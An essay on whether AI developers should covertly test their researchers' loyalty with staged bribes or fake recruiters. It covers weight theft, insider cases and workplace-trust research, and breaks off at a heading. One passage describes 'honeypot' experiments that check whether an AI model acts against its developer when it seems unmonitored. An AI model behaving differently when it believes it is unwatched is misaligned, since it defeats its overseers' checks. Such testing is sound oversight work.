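# Covert loyalty testing in research laboratories: effects on trust, retention and whistleblowing

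## What covert loyalty tests are and why AI developers might use them

In a covert loyalty test, an employer secretly stages a temptation or approach to see whether an employee betrays the employer or reports the incident. Companies that build advanced AI have a particular reason to consider such tests, because one employee with the right access could give a foreign state a model that was very expensive to train. But a company that deceives its researchers may lose their trust, drive them to leave, or teach them to keep quiet when they see something dangerous.

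A covert loyalty test at a company that trains large AI models might target a researcher who can read the files that hold the company's best model. A woman who works for the company's security team approaches the researcher at a conference. She poses as a consultant to investors and offers $1,000 for an hour's conversation about the industry. The researcher agrees. On a second call, she asks how the company stores its models and who can open them. On a third, she offers $500,000 for a copy. She follows a script written by the security team, and the head of security receives her report on the researcher the next morning.

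The security team will treat taking the money as disloyalty and refusing and reporting the offer as loyalty, but many responses fit neither category. A researcher who refuses and says nothing may have something to hide, may have thought the consultant was a crank, or may be embarrassed about the first $1,000. Another may pretend to be interested for a week, hoping to have more to report to security. The test therefore measures both honesty under temptation and the habit of reporting, and an employer might care about only one of them.

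The test starts slowly to imitate real recruitment. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, said that recruiters rarely begin by asking for secrets. They may first approach someone at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. He said the warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and encouragement to keep things quiet. O'Neill was talking about executives, but his description fits researchers well enough. A realistic test would therefore have to run for weeks and exploit friendship, perhaps even romance. A blunt email offer from a stranger would be kinder to the employee, but the employer would learn much less from it.

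### How the tests differ from other security measures

The bait in a covert loyalty test is called the lure. It can be an offer of money, a planted document or a false identity. In a false-flag approach, the tester poses as an agent of another country or organisation, as the consultant with the imaginary investors did. The employer is looking for insiders, people who use their authorised access to harm the organisation, whether because they have been bribed or blackmailed or because they are angry.

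Unlike covert loyalty testing, monitoring means recording what employees do in their ordinary work, without staging anything. If a log shows that a researcher copied a very large file at midnight, the researcher did that unprompted. Background vetting is a check of a person's history and circumstances (criminal record, debts, foreign ties), usually before hiring and usually with the person's knowledge.

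To trace a leak with a canary trap, an employer gives each suspect a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. The employer makes the employee no offer, and the document may be genuine. A canary trap is harder to distinguish from a loyalty test when the employer invents a document to tempt a particular suspect and leaves it where that person will find it.

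Covert loyalty tests most closely resemble fake phishing emails. Many companies send their staff messages that imitate a fraudster's attempt to steal a password, and record who clicks. Both kinds of test are staged and arrive without warning, but an employee who clicks on a fake phishing email has made a careless mistake, whereas one who fails a covert loyalty test has apparently chosen to betray the company.

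An employer can also give general notice, which means telling staff that tests take place without saying when or in what form. A test under general notice is still covert in the sense used here, because an employee approached by a fake consultant does not know that this particular consultant is fake.

The test can produce false positives, meaning loyal employees who fail it, such as the researcher who was deliberately misleading the consultant. How far an employer can rely on a failed test depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real insiders among the people tested. Nobody knows that share for AI developers, though it is presumably small.

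### Model weights and the people who can reach them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, they are an attractive target for thieves because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use. Training takes huge amounts of computing power and data, and reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones behind these figures, but training a model still costs far more than running it.

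A stolen copy also comes without most of the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that did the work, made this point in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer can monitor how customers use its model, but not how a thief uses a stolen copy on other machines. The thief can also undo any training to refuse dangerous requests.

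RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Most are technical or physical, but one category, human intelligence, includes bribes, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. The experts differed a good deal over how feasible the human intelligence attacks are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put serious effort into reducing it. This evidence is informed opinion rather than a count of thefts, though a count would be too low because, as RAND warned, many state operations never become public.

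RAND's own account suggests that a company could secure its weights very well and still depend on the loyalty of the people who know how it builds them. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and a company can put them behind interfaces that let staff use the model but not copy it. The architecture, meaning the model's design before training, is far smaller, and an engineer can memorize it and take it out of the building.

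In Nevo's example, a chief executive is 98% confident that each of 50 employees who can read the weights would not steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one steals the weights is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly claim such confidence in 50 people.

The 98% confidence figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured a rate of theft. At that level of confidence, cutting the number of readers from 50 to 10 would lower the chance of a theft to about 18%. To get the same result with all 50 readers, the chief executive would have to be about 99.6% sure of each. A covert loyalty test is one way of trying to gain that extra certainty, whether or not it works.

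RAND also built a scale of protection that the industry now uses widely. It sorted attackers into five classes, each able to do everything that the class below it can do, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that each level should stop:

- SL1 is protection against amateurs.
- SL2 lies between that and protection against organised crime.
- SL3 should keep out cybercrime syndicates and other capable groups that have no state behind them.
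- SL4 is the first level meant for state-backed attackers.
- SL5 is meant for the most capable states, working with their full resources.

RAND placed disgruntled employees in its third tier of attackers. An employee recruited by a state is harder to defend against, because they combine inside access with the state's resources.

By the end of 2026, the leading companies had not reached the security levels meant to withstand state attackers. The Financial Times reported on 4 December, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report had already described sophisticated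 insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no frontier developer met that standard.

States have used insiders at technology companies before. US prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of passing users' private information to Saudi officials, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, had received payments from a Saudi official, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, and a jury convicted him in August 2022. In March 2024 the department announced charges against a Google engineer accused of moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. Neither case involves the weights of a frontier model. They show that outsiders can obtain a technology company's information through its employees, but they are little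 evidence of how often anyone tries this at an AI developer.

Covert loyalty tests could imitate some of these routes better than others. Bribery is easy to stage. Extortion is harder, because the employer would have to threaten the employee, and a company's lawyers seem unlikely to agree to that. Someone whom a foreign service has placed in the company would also be hard to catch, because they are already paid by that service and could win the security team's confidence by promptly reporting a stranger's offer. The tests are best suited to an employee who has not yet betrayed anybody but might do so for money.

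### What developers were known to do by late 2026

AI developers were treating their own staff as a security risk well before anyone publicly asked whether they should deceive them. The Financial Times described their measures on 24 November 2026, relying partly on people familiar with the companies' plans. According to the summary in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff, and told the newspaper that it used strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta kept its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and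 even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

Anthropic also described the threat in a filing with the US securities regulator. It said that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. These risks match what RAND calls candidate placement and extortion.

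Ma, citing the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes an OpenAI job advertisement for a senior investigator who would look for threats by combining evidence from logs, digital forensics, access records and interviews. The post requires at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. Early in 2024, OpenAI had advertised for a more ordinary insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. Huxiu also reports that security officers advise companies to look into employees' social lives and finances, and perhaps to use polygraphs. These measures would be intrusive, but an employee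 taking a polygraph knows they are being tested, unlike an employee in a covert loyalty test.

The issue became news after OpenAI found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that security footage placed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The company installed a camera, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources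 say* (2026) reports that some former employees were not surprised that someone had managed to plant a recorder.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. ifeng's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that he faces one charge, interception of oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Whether a foreign state was involved is disputed. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that a judge first held him without bail after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November the same judge granted him release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret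 theft, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

So it would be premature to call the case state espionage or Alfozan a proven insider. OpenAI's steps to identify a suspect are clearer. The company only monitored and did not tempt anyone. It found a real device, went through its footage and watched to see who came back.

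There is no known public record of a frontier AI developer staging a recruitment approach to its own staff. The public accounts describe vetting, closed areas, monitoring and investigation. Hiring former intelligence officers, who will be familiar with false-flag approaches, is not evidence that a company uses them. The lack of a public record is also not strong evidence that no company does, since a covert programme that worked as intended would leave few public traces. Interest in realistic exercises is growing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes standards for simulated attacks on AI systems and their infrastructure among the most cost-effective steps the field could take.

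This lack of a record limits what anyone can claim about how such tests affect AI researchers. The nearest evidence comes from weapons laboratories, counterintelligence cases, workplace experiments and research on whistleblowing. Some of it should apply to AI researchers, because people probably resent deception for much the same reasons everywhere. But some may not, because a weapons scientist accepts government secrecy as a condition of the job and has few other places to do the same work, while an AI researcher can often move to a nearby competitor.

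### Trust, retention and whistleblowing

Security is what the employer hopes to gain from a covert loyalty test. The possible losses fall under trust, retention and whistleblowing.

Felt distrust is an employee's belief that their employer does not trust them. This belief need not match what the employer actually does. Employees can come to feel distrusted after hearing that a colleague met a fake consultant, even if they never meet one themselves. Those who have passed several tests without noticing may not feel distrusted at all. Felt distrust therefore depends largely on whether employees find out about the tests.

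Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. It is narrower than trust in the company. A researcher may feel free to tell close colleagues that an experiment is broken and still be wary of the security department. A covert test could damage psychological safety as well as trust in the company, particularly if the security team used one of those colleagues to approach the researcher.

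Staff retention also affects security, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, usually legally and often to a rival. If a testing programme caught one insider but drove out ten loyal researchers, it might spread more of the company's knowledge than it protected.

Whistleblowing is reporting suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever the motive. Espionage is secretly gathering or passing on information to benefit a foreign power or, in industrial espionage, a competitor. These categories sometimes overlap. Suppose a researcher finds that a model behaves dangerously in testing, and managers dismiss the finding. Reporting it to the board is whistleblowing but not a leak. Giving the confidential test results to a journalist, hoping publicity will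 force the company to act, is probably both. Selling the model's launch date to a gossip site is only a leak, and copying the weights for a foreign intelligence service is espionage.

Companies punish leaks. Huxiu notes, for example, that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. But from the outside, and early on, a whistleblower and a spy can look much alike, because both are employees talking to a stranger about confidential work. An employee who has heard about one fake consultant, in turn, has reason to wonder whether the next journalist or government official to get in touch also works for the security team.

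## The case for testing staff covertly

A security chief arguing for covert tests would probably begin with the limits of technical defences. A company can isolate the machines that hold its model weights and require two people to approve every copy, but a recruiter can bribe an administrator, or both approvers. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked. One came from Meta, which had shared the weights with outside researchers. The other came from Mistral, a French developer, which blamed a customer's employee. There is no public sign of a bribe in either case, but neither company could get the files back once someone had posted them online.

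A company's methods are even harder to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole a year's worth of them could get roughly three times as much out of the same chips. These ideas exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and an employee can give them away in conversation. Experts who took part in the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

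Part of that risk comes from employees who reveal things by accident, at conferences or among friends, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warned about. These disclosures have little to do with loyalty. A staged bribe would not identify these employees, but a fake consultant who only asked questions might.

### Realism and deterrence

If staff are the weak point, the security chief will want to know how they would respond to a recruiter. Asking them is not much use, because almost everyone will say they would report a bribe, and most of them probably believe it. An announced exercise has the same flaw. Employees who know that the recruiter is a consultant working for the security team have no money at stake and every reason to give the right answer. On this view, only an approach that employees believe is real can show what they would do.

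Real approaches can also be hard to recognise. *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that US authorities had seized websites that posed as consulting companies. Prosecutors said the sites offered paid research to meet people with national security expertise. Someone who accepted such an offer might write several harmless reports before the client asked for anything secret. Training staff to turn away spies does little to help an employee who thinks the spy is a client. A covert test modelled on these sites would show whether staff notice when the questions change and, if they do, whether they know whom to tell.

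Even a realistic test shows only how an employee behaves at one moment. Someone who refuses an offer in March might accept one in October, after a divorce or a missed promotion. The company could repeat the tests, but each one gives staff another chance to discover the programme.

Covert tests might still be useful if staff found out about them, because they might deter staff from accepting real offers. Suppose a recruiter offers an employee $500,000, and the employee expects to lose $5 million in pay, shares and future work if the offer is fake and they accept it. If p is the chance that the offer is fake, the expected gain from accepting is 0.5 × (1 − p) and the expected loss is 5 × p, in millions of dollars. They are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, even an employee with no scruples would do better to refuse. Real offers are presumably rare, so the company would not need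 many fake ones. If foreign intelligence services approached ten employees a year, one staged approach a year would bring the share of fakes to 1/11.

A state-funded recruiter could respond by offering more money. At $5 million, the employee would break even at a 50% chance of a trap. The recruiter could also prove that the approach was genuine by threatening the employee's family, which an employer could hardly do. The calculation also depends on the share of approaches the employee believes are fake, rather than the true share, so the programme can deter staff only if they have heard of it.

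Covert tests are most realistic when staff don't know that tests exist, but they can deter only staff who know about them. The obvious compromise is to tell staff in general terms that tests take place. This would make them warier of strangers, but they would be just as wary of a real recruiter, so a test would still be a fair guide to their behaviour as long as they could not tell the tester from a recruiter.

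Covert tests might also make real recruiters' work harder by teaching staff to report approaches. If a foreign intelligence service approached five employees and each had a 10% chance of telling the security team, the chance that all five would keep quiet would be 59% (0.9^5). If regular testing raised the reporting rate to 30%, that chance would fall to 17%, and a single report could expose the whole operation. These rates are invented, and there is no public evidence that covert tests have raised reporting at an AI developer. Testing could also reduce reporting if employees assumed that all odd approaches were tests and stopped mentioning them.

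### The nearest published proposals

The closest thing to a public call for such tests in AI is Nevo's 2025 proposal, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that the US government run quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). The testers would also use insider credentials to check the defences against rogue employees, and the developer would have to fix any critical weakness quickly.

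The exercises would involve deceiving some staff. A tester might ring an engineer, pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password. Like a fake phishing email, that call tests the engineer's caution rather than their loyalty. Testing with insider credentials is even less like a loyalty test, because the tester logs in with an employee's level of access and sees how much they can steal, without tempting any employee. For personnel, Nevo separately proposed better screening, tighter access controls, monitoring, and clear procedures for staff who receive threats or notice something suspicious, but not staged bribes or fake recruiters.

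RAND's work gives covert loyalty tests less support than its warnings about insiders might suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, modelled on SL1 to SL5. The third level introduces insider-threat programmes, and the top two add vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. None of the measures named in their summary is a staged offer, although the term "insider-threat programme" is loose enough that it could include one. They presented the levels as what protection would probably require and left companies to decide whether it was worth the cost.

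RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights lists bribery as one way to steal them, but its feasibility ratings were rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Even if bribery is a serious threat, it doesn't follow that employers should offer staff fake bribes, since vetting, monitoring and giving fewer people access also address it.

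In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) set out what developers should tell regulators about the risks of using their own models internally. They considered the means, motive and opportunity of both rogue employees and misbehaving AI models. To judge a model's motives, they recommended "honeypot" experiments, in which the model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against the developer's interests. This is very close to a covert loyalty test, with a model in place of the employee. To judge employees' motives, they asked only for information about vetting, security violations and the handling of staff who cause concern.

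They did want companies to commission simulated attacks based on insider scenarios, including ones where a foreign intelligence service helps the insider. They also asked whether staff are trained to recognise coercion and have a confidential way to report it. A company could do all of this without tempting anyone. Delaney and colleagues advised developers to give regulators the details of their insider defences in confidence, since publishing them could help a malicious employee. A developer that tested its staff might therefore tell only its regulator.

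### Rippling and Deel

The best-known recent example of a company setting a trap for a suspected spy involves Rippling and Deel, rivals that sell payroll and human resources software. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel in California, alleging that Deel had paid a Rippling employee in Dublin, Keith O'Brien, to pass on confidential information. Deel denies it.

Rippling became suspicious when its security team noticed from company records that an employee was using its systems oddly, according to Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy* (2025). Over about four months, the employee had searched for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day and had made more than 6,000 searches in Slack, the company's internal chat service. Roddan's *Inside the Nasty Feud Between Deel and Rippling* adds that the employee, O'Brien, had allegedly searched for Roddan's name 15 times while Roddan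 was reporting on the two companies. An unusually curious employee might have done all this without being a spy.

To bait a suspected spy, Rippling created an empty Slack channel called "d-defectors" and wrote a letter implying that the channel held messages of interest to Deel. It sent the letter to Deel's chairman (the chief executive's father), its head of US legal affairs and an outside lawyer. According to Rippling, the suspect searched for the channel for the first time within hours.

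Rippling gave the name of an unused channel to the people it suspected of directing O'Brien, rather than to O'Brien himself, and waited to see whether he would look for it. The method is closer to a canary trap than to a staged bribe, because it depends on tracing the path of a piece of information. It was also unlikely to catch an innocent person. A loyal employee might accept a drink from a fake consultant, but would have little reason to look for an unused channel just after a competitor had learned its name.

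If Rippling's account is right, the search is strong evidence that information passed from at least one of the three recipients to O'Brien. It does not show which of them passed it on, how many people handled it along the way or who was in charge. Rippling said the trap conclusively proved that Deel's senior leadership was involved, but the search alone does not support a claim that strong.

O'Brien later supplied much of the missing detail in a sworn statement to the Irish High Court, covered in The Irish Times' *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm* (2025). He said that he got to know Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, after applying unsuccessfully for a job there. He said that in about September 2024, when he was thinking of leaving Rippling, Bouaziz suggested that he stay and spy for €5,000 a month. According to O'Brien, Bouaziz told him what to search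 for, and he sent back screenshots and recordings. When Rippling obtained a court order to inspect his devices, O'Brien reset his phone and later destroyed it with an axe.

O'Brien also said that one of Deel's lawyers had directed him to claim that Rippling was harassing him for reporting payments to Russia that broke sanctions. He made a report to Ireland's central bank that he now calls false. Deel, however, claims that Rippling retaliated against O'Brien and traumatised him until he lied about Deel in his statement, according to Axios' *Deel replies to Rippling's espionage allegations* (2025). The courts may therefore have to decide whether he was a real whistleblower or a spy posing as one.

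O'Brien's confession warrants some care. He admits lying to the authorities, and he signed a co-operation agreement with Rippling on 27 March 2025, less than a week before the court heard his statement. The Irish Times' *Deel executives can be removed as defendants in espionage case* (2026) reports that Rippling later dropped its case against him. But the statement exposes him to prosecution, and it fits the search records that Rippling described before he began to co-operate.

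The litigation was still under way in September 2026. In January, PYMNTS's *Justice Department Investigates Allegations That Deel Recruited Spy at Rival Firm Rippling* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that US prosecutors had issued grand jury subpoenas. Deel said it was not aware of a criminal investigation. In February, federal judge Charles Breyer found Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret allegations sufficient for the lawsuit to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). He did not decide whether they were true. In March, the Irish High Court removed Bouaziz and two of Deel's lawyers as defendants in the Irish case on procedural grounds, leaving Deel as a defendant.

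In the next major ruling, on 25 September, Breyer refused Deel's request to exclude O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*). Deel had sought the exclusion because O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of its questions and requests, partly by invoking his right not to incriminate himself.

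An AI developer could easily copy Rippling's trap, since it needs little more than search logs and a believable letter. A foreign intelligence service might be harder to fool than a business rival, and might wait weeks before acting on such a tip. But the case is weak evidence for testing staff with staged approaches from strangers. O'Brien says he was recruited by a chief executive he already knew, who had no need to hide his identity. Even while taking Deel's money, O'Brien could have passed a covert test by reporting the staged approach.

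### Two FBI stings on scientists

The FBI has used false-flag approaches that are much more like the tests an AI developer might run. Stewart Nozette was a space scientist who had held US security clearances as high as top secret. In September 2009 an undercover FBI employee phoned him, claiming to work for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and met him at a Washington hotel. Nozette agreed to answer questions for money. Over the following weeks he left envelopes of classified information about US satellites in a post office box and collected about $11,000 in cash. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011, and in 2012 a judge sentenced him to 13 years in prison for that and for earlier fraud and tax offences.

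Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, until 1988. Twenty years later he began dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Mascheroni said he could help Venezuela build a nuclear bomb within ten years, and he delivered a 132-page document on the subject that contained classified weapons data. He accepted $20,000 in cash and asked for far more. He pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2015. His wife, who had been working at the laboratory as a technical writer, was also involved and was sentenced to a year and a day.

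A defender of covert tests could fairly say that both operations exposed people who were willing to sell secrets, and produced evidence strong enough for guilty pleas. They also show that a false flag can fool highly intelligent people with long experience of government secrecy. But US prosecutors did not accuse Israel or Venezuela of seeking the information, and no one can know whether either man would have found a real buyer if the FBI had not posed as one. It is also unclear from two convictions how often such approaches work, because the public rarely hears about people who refuse.

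The FBI had reasons to choose these two men. Investigators looking into Nozette's finances had found classified documents at his home and an old email in which he threatened to take a secret programme abroad. Mascheroni was bitter that the US government had rejected his ideas about laser fusion, and said this was why he had turned to Venezuela. Rippling, too, had evidence of months of strange searches before it wrote its letter. In all three cases, the investigators already suspected one person and used a lure to find out whether they were right.

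A testing programme at an AI developer would select people for their access, with no evidence against them. The nearest precedent is in policing, where some forces stage integrity tests on officers picked at random. When a suspect fails a test, the failure confirms earlier evidence, but an employee chosen at random may have failed through confusion or bad luck. If one in 500 employees with access would sell the weights, a company that tested them all would also have to deceive 499 loyal people to find that one. Stings on suspects can deter others without deceiving so many loyal people, because anyone who has read about Nozette has reason to doubt the next caller who claims to be from Mossad.

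## The case against deceiving one's own staff

An opponent of covert tests would probably start with the 499 loyal employees who pass. The company has lied to all of them, and some will eventually find out. Critics argue that such lies harm a company in ways its security team is unlikely to notice, and some would object even if the lies did no harm. Most of the research behind these arguments concerns open monitoring or ordinary lies, so it supports the critics only by analogy.

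### How distrust feeds itself

In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland published an experiment on how supervising others affects the supervisor. Participants oversaw two subordinates who did similar work, but watched one more closely than the other. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) reports that participants came to trust the closely watched one less. Strickland had decided at random whom each participant would watch, according to *To Build Trust, Cut Down on Surveillance* by the Stanford management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer. When participants could choose whom to watch during a second task, they picked the same person again, although that person had done nothing to deserve it.

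The likely explanation is that supervisors attribute a monitored worker's good behaviour to the monitoring. Pfeffer concludes that a supervisor who is always watching can never learn whether a worker is trustworthy, because the worker has no chance to show it unwatched.

Employees can make this worse by trying to avoid surveillance. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary from Ethical Systems, describes a cycle identified by Anteby and Chan, in which staff dodge surveillance they resent and managers treat the dodging as a reason for more. At an AI developer, a researcher who had heard about fake consultants might move harmless conversations to a private phone, and an investigator could easily misread the switch. Cohen (2021), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, points to evidence of the opposite cycle, in which employees tend to become reliable when supervisors treat them as reliable.

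Defenders of covert tests have a good answer to Strickland as long as staff don't know about the programme. An employee who turns down $500,000, believing that nobody from the company is watching, has shown honesty when unobserved, which a watched worker cannot show. Once staff know about the programme, the employee may simply have spotted a trap, and the security chief, much like Strickland's supervisors, cannot tell whether the employee is trustworthy. However, watching does not always reduce trust. In experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues, people who saw a partner behave well often trusted the partner more, even when the partner had known about the monitoring.

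Staff may also become suspicious of one another. Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, studied why people who feel under scrutiny assume that other people's behaviour is aimed at them. For example, they may think a colleague who walks past without saying hello is angry with them, when the colleague may just be distracted. Kramer gave 204 business students eight short stories in which a fellow student might have betrayed their trust, and asked how likely it was that the behaviour was deliberate and directed at them. First-year students found this more likely than second-years did (an average rating of 3.62 against 3.44), and had also reported feeling more self-conscious around other students.

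The gap is small, the stories were imaginary, and nobody was secretly testing the students' loyalty. Still, if newcomers are more inclined to take things personally, a rumour about fake approaches could do more harm at a fast-growing AI company, where many staff are new.

Kramer distinguished irrational distrust from rational distrust, which rests on past dealings with a person or institution. In a company that runs covert tests, an employee who suspects a friendly stranger of working for the security team may well be right. Kramer began the paper with an exchange from *Catch-22* in which Yossarian complains that people are trying to kill him. Clevinger replies that they are shooting at everyone, and Yossarian asks what difference that makes. Similarly, a company that picks its test subjects at random can assure employees that they aren't being singled out, but any of them may still be tested.

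Some suspicion is useful. Kramer's later *Organizational Paranoia* considers what purposes it might serve, and Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) discuss the idea of an optimal level of distrust in their review of research on organisations. Researchers whom foreign intelligence services approach should be wary of generous consultants. The dispute is over whether a company can make them wary of outsiders without also making them wary of each other. This is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether the security team ever uses a colleague as bait.

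The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his co-authors Petrova and Goldstein argued in *The Hidden Costs of Organizational Dishonesty* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that cheating customers or suppliers may raise a company's profits at first but harms it later, in ways that its accounts rarely show. Its reputation suffers. Honest employees are unhappy working there, while people who are comfortable with cheating fit in and may cheat the company too. The company may then spend heavily on surveillance to stop thefts that its own conduct encouraged.

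This argument applies only partly to covert tests, which deceive insiders and are meant to protect the company rather than make money. Employees may forgive that more easily, as many seem to forgive fake phishing emails. The point about honest employees applies most directly to the security team, whose members would have to befriend colleagues under false pretences and write reports on them. Those who dislike this may ask for a transfer, leaving the work to people who don't mind it.

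### Broken promises and crowded-out loyalty

Employment also rests on unwritten promises. The organisational psychologist Denise Rousseau gave this idea its modern form in the late 1980s, defining a psychological contract as what an employee believes they and the employer owe each other. A researcher who works through weekends may believe that the company owes them honesty in return, whatever the written contract says. Because the psychological contract consists of the employee's beliefs, a company can break it without knowing what the employee thinks it promised.

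Researchers in this field distinguish a breach, when an employee notices that the employer has fallen short, from a violation, the anger and sense of betrayal that may follow. *Hospital doctors' trust relations at work* reports that doctors' trust rose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, as they came to expect that their employers would value them more and give them more autonomy. When this did not last, a longstanding sense of breach became one of violation, and many doctors planned to retire early or work less.

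These were plans to leave, not actual departures, and the doctors had been disappointed rather than subjected to a staged deception. But an AI developer may raise expectations in a similar way if it recruits researchers by telling them it trusts them with work of historic importance. Discovering that a consultant was fake would shock staff more there than at a company that had promised them little.

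The economist Bruno Frey made a related argument about monitoring in 1993. Close control makes misconduct riskier, which should discourage it. But employees also infer that their employer expects them to misbehave when nobody is looking, and this can weaken the loyalty that had kept most of them honest. Frey expected this second effect, which economists call crowding out, to matter most where the employer and employee had a personal relationship built on trust. *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers put in less effort when a manager, rather than a random device, had given them less responsibility, although their pay was the same.

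A testing programme involves so many loyal people that even a tiny effect on each of them could matter. Suppose 500 employees can reach the weights, and one of them has a 50% chance of stealing them. A programme that halved this chance would prevent an average of 0.25 thefts. That benefit would disappear if the programme also added a 1 in 2,000 chance of theft by each of the other 499. These numbers are invented, and a resentful researcher seems much more likely to resign or lose interest than to become a thief. But those lesser harms are easier to provoke, and small increases in their likelihood would also add up across the staff.

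Kramer and Cook, in *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, summarise an argument by Gary Miller that reaches a similar conclusion without relying on loyalty. Miller described a tacit bargain in which supervisors relax their monitoring and workers put in more effort than they have to. Either side can punish the other, the supervisor by watching closely and the worker by doing the bare minimum. More control may therefore produce less effort even from people who care only about themselves. If Miller is right, a company that regretted its tests might restore the bargain by stopping them, although on Frey's account the workers' loyalty might already be gone.

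One reply is that covert testing breaks no promise if the employer never promised not to do it. Scientists at weapons laboratories accept questions about their debts and foreign friends because of what they work on, and researchers with access to dangerous AI models could accept similar scrutiny. A company could put covert tests in the employment contract and let applicants decide whether to sign. This seems fair to a new recruit with other job offers, but less fair to someone who joined five years earlier and would lose valuable shares by refusing the new terms.

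Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray report in *Why Lies Don't Pay in Negotiations and the Workplace* that even undetected lies damage professional relationships, which weakens the defence that employees cannot resent a lie they never discover. They studied negotiators, who deal directly with the people they lie to, whereas a fake consultant may never see the researcher again. But the head of security, who has read the consultant's report, will still see the researcher at work.

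### Why laboratories might suffer more

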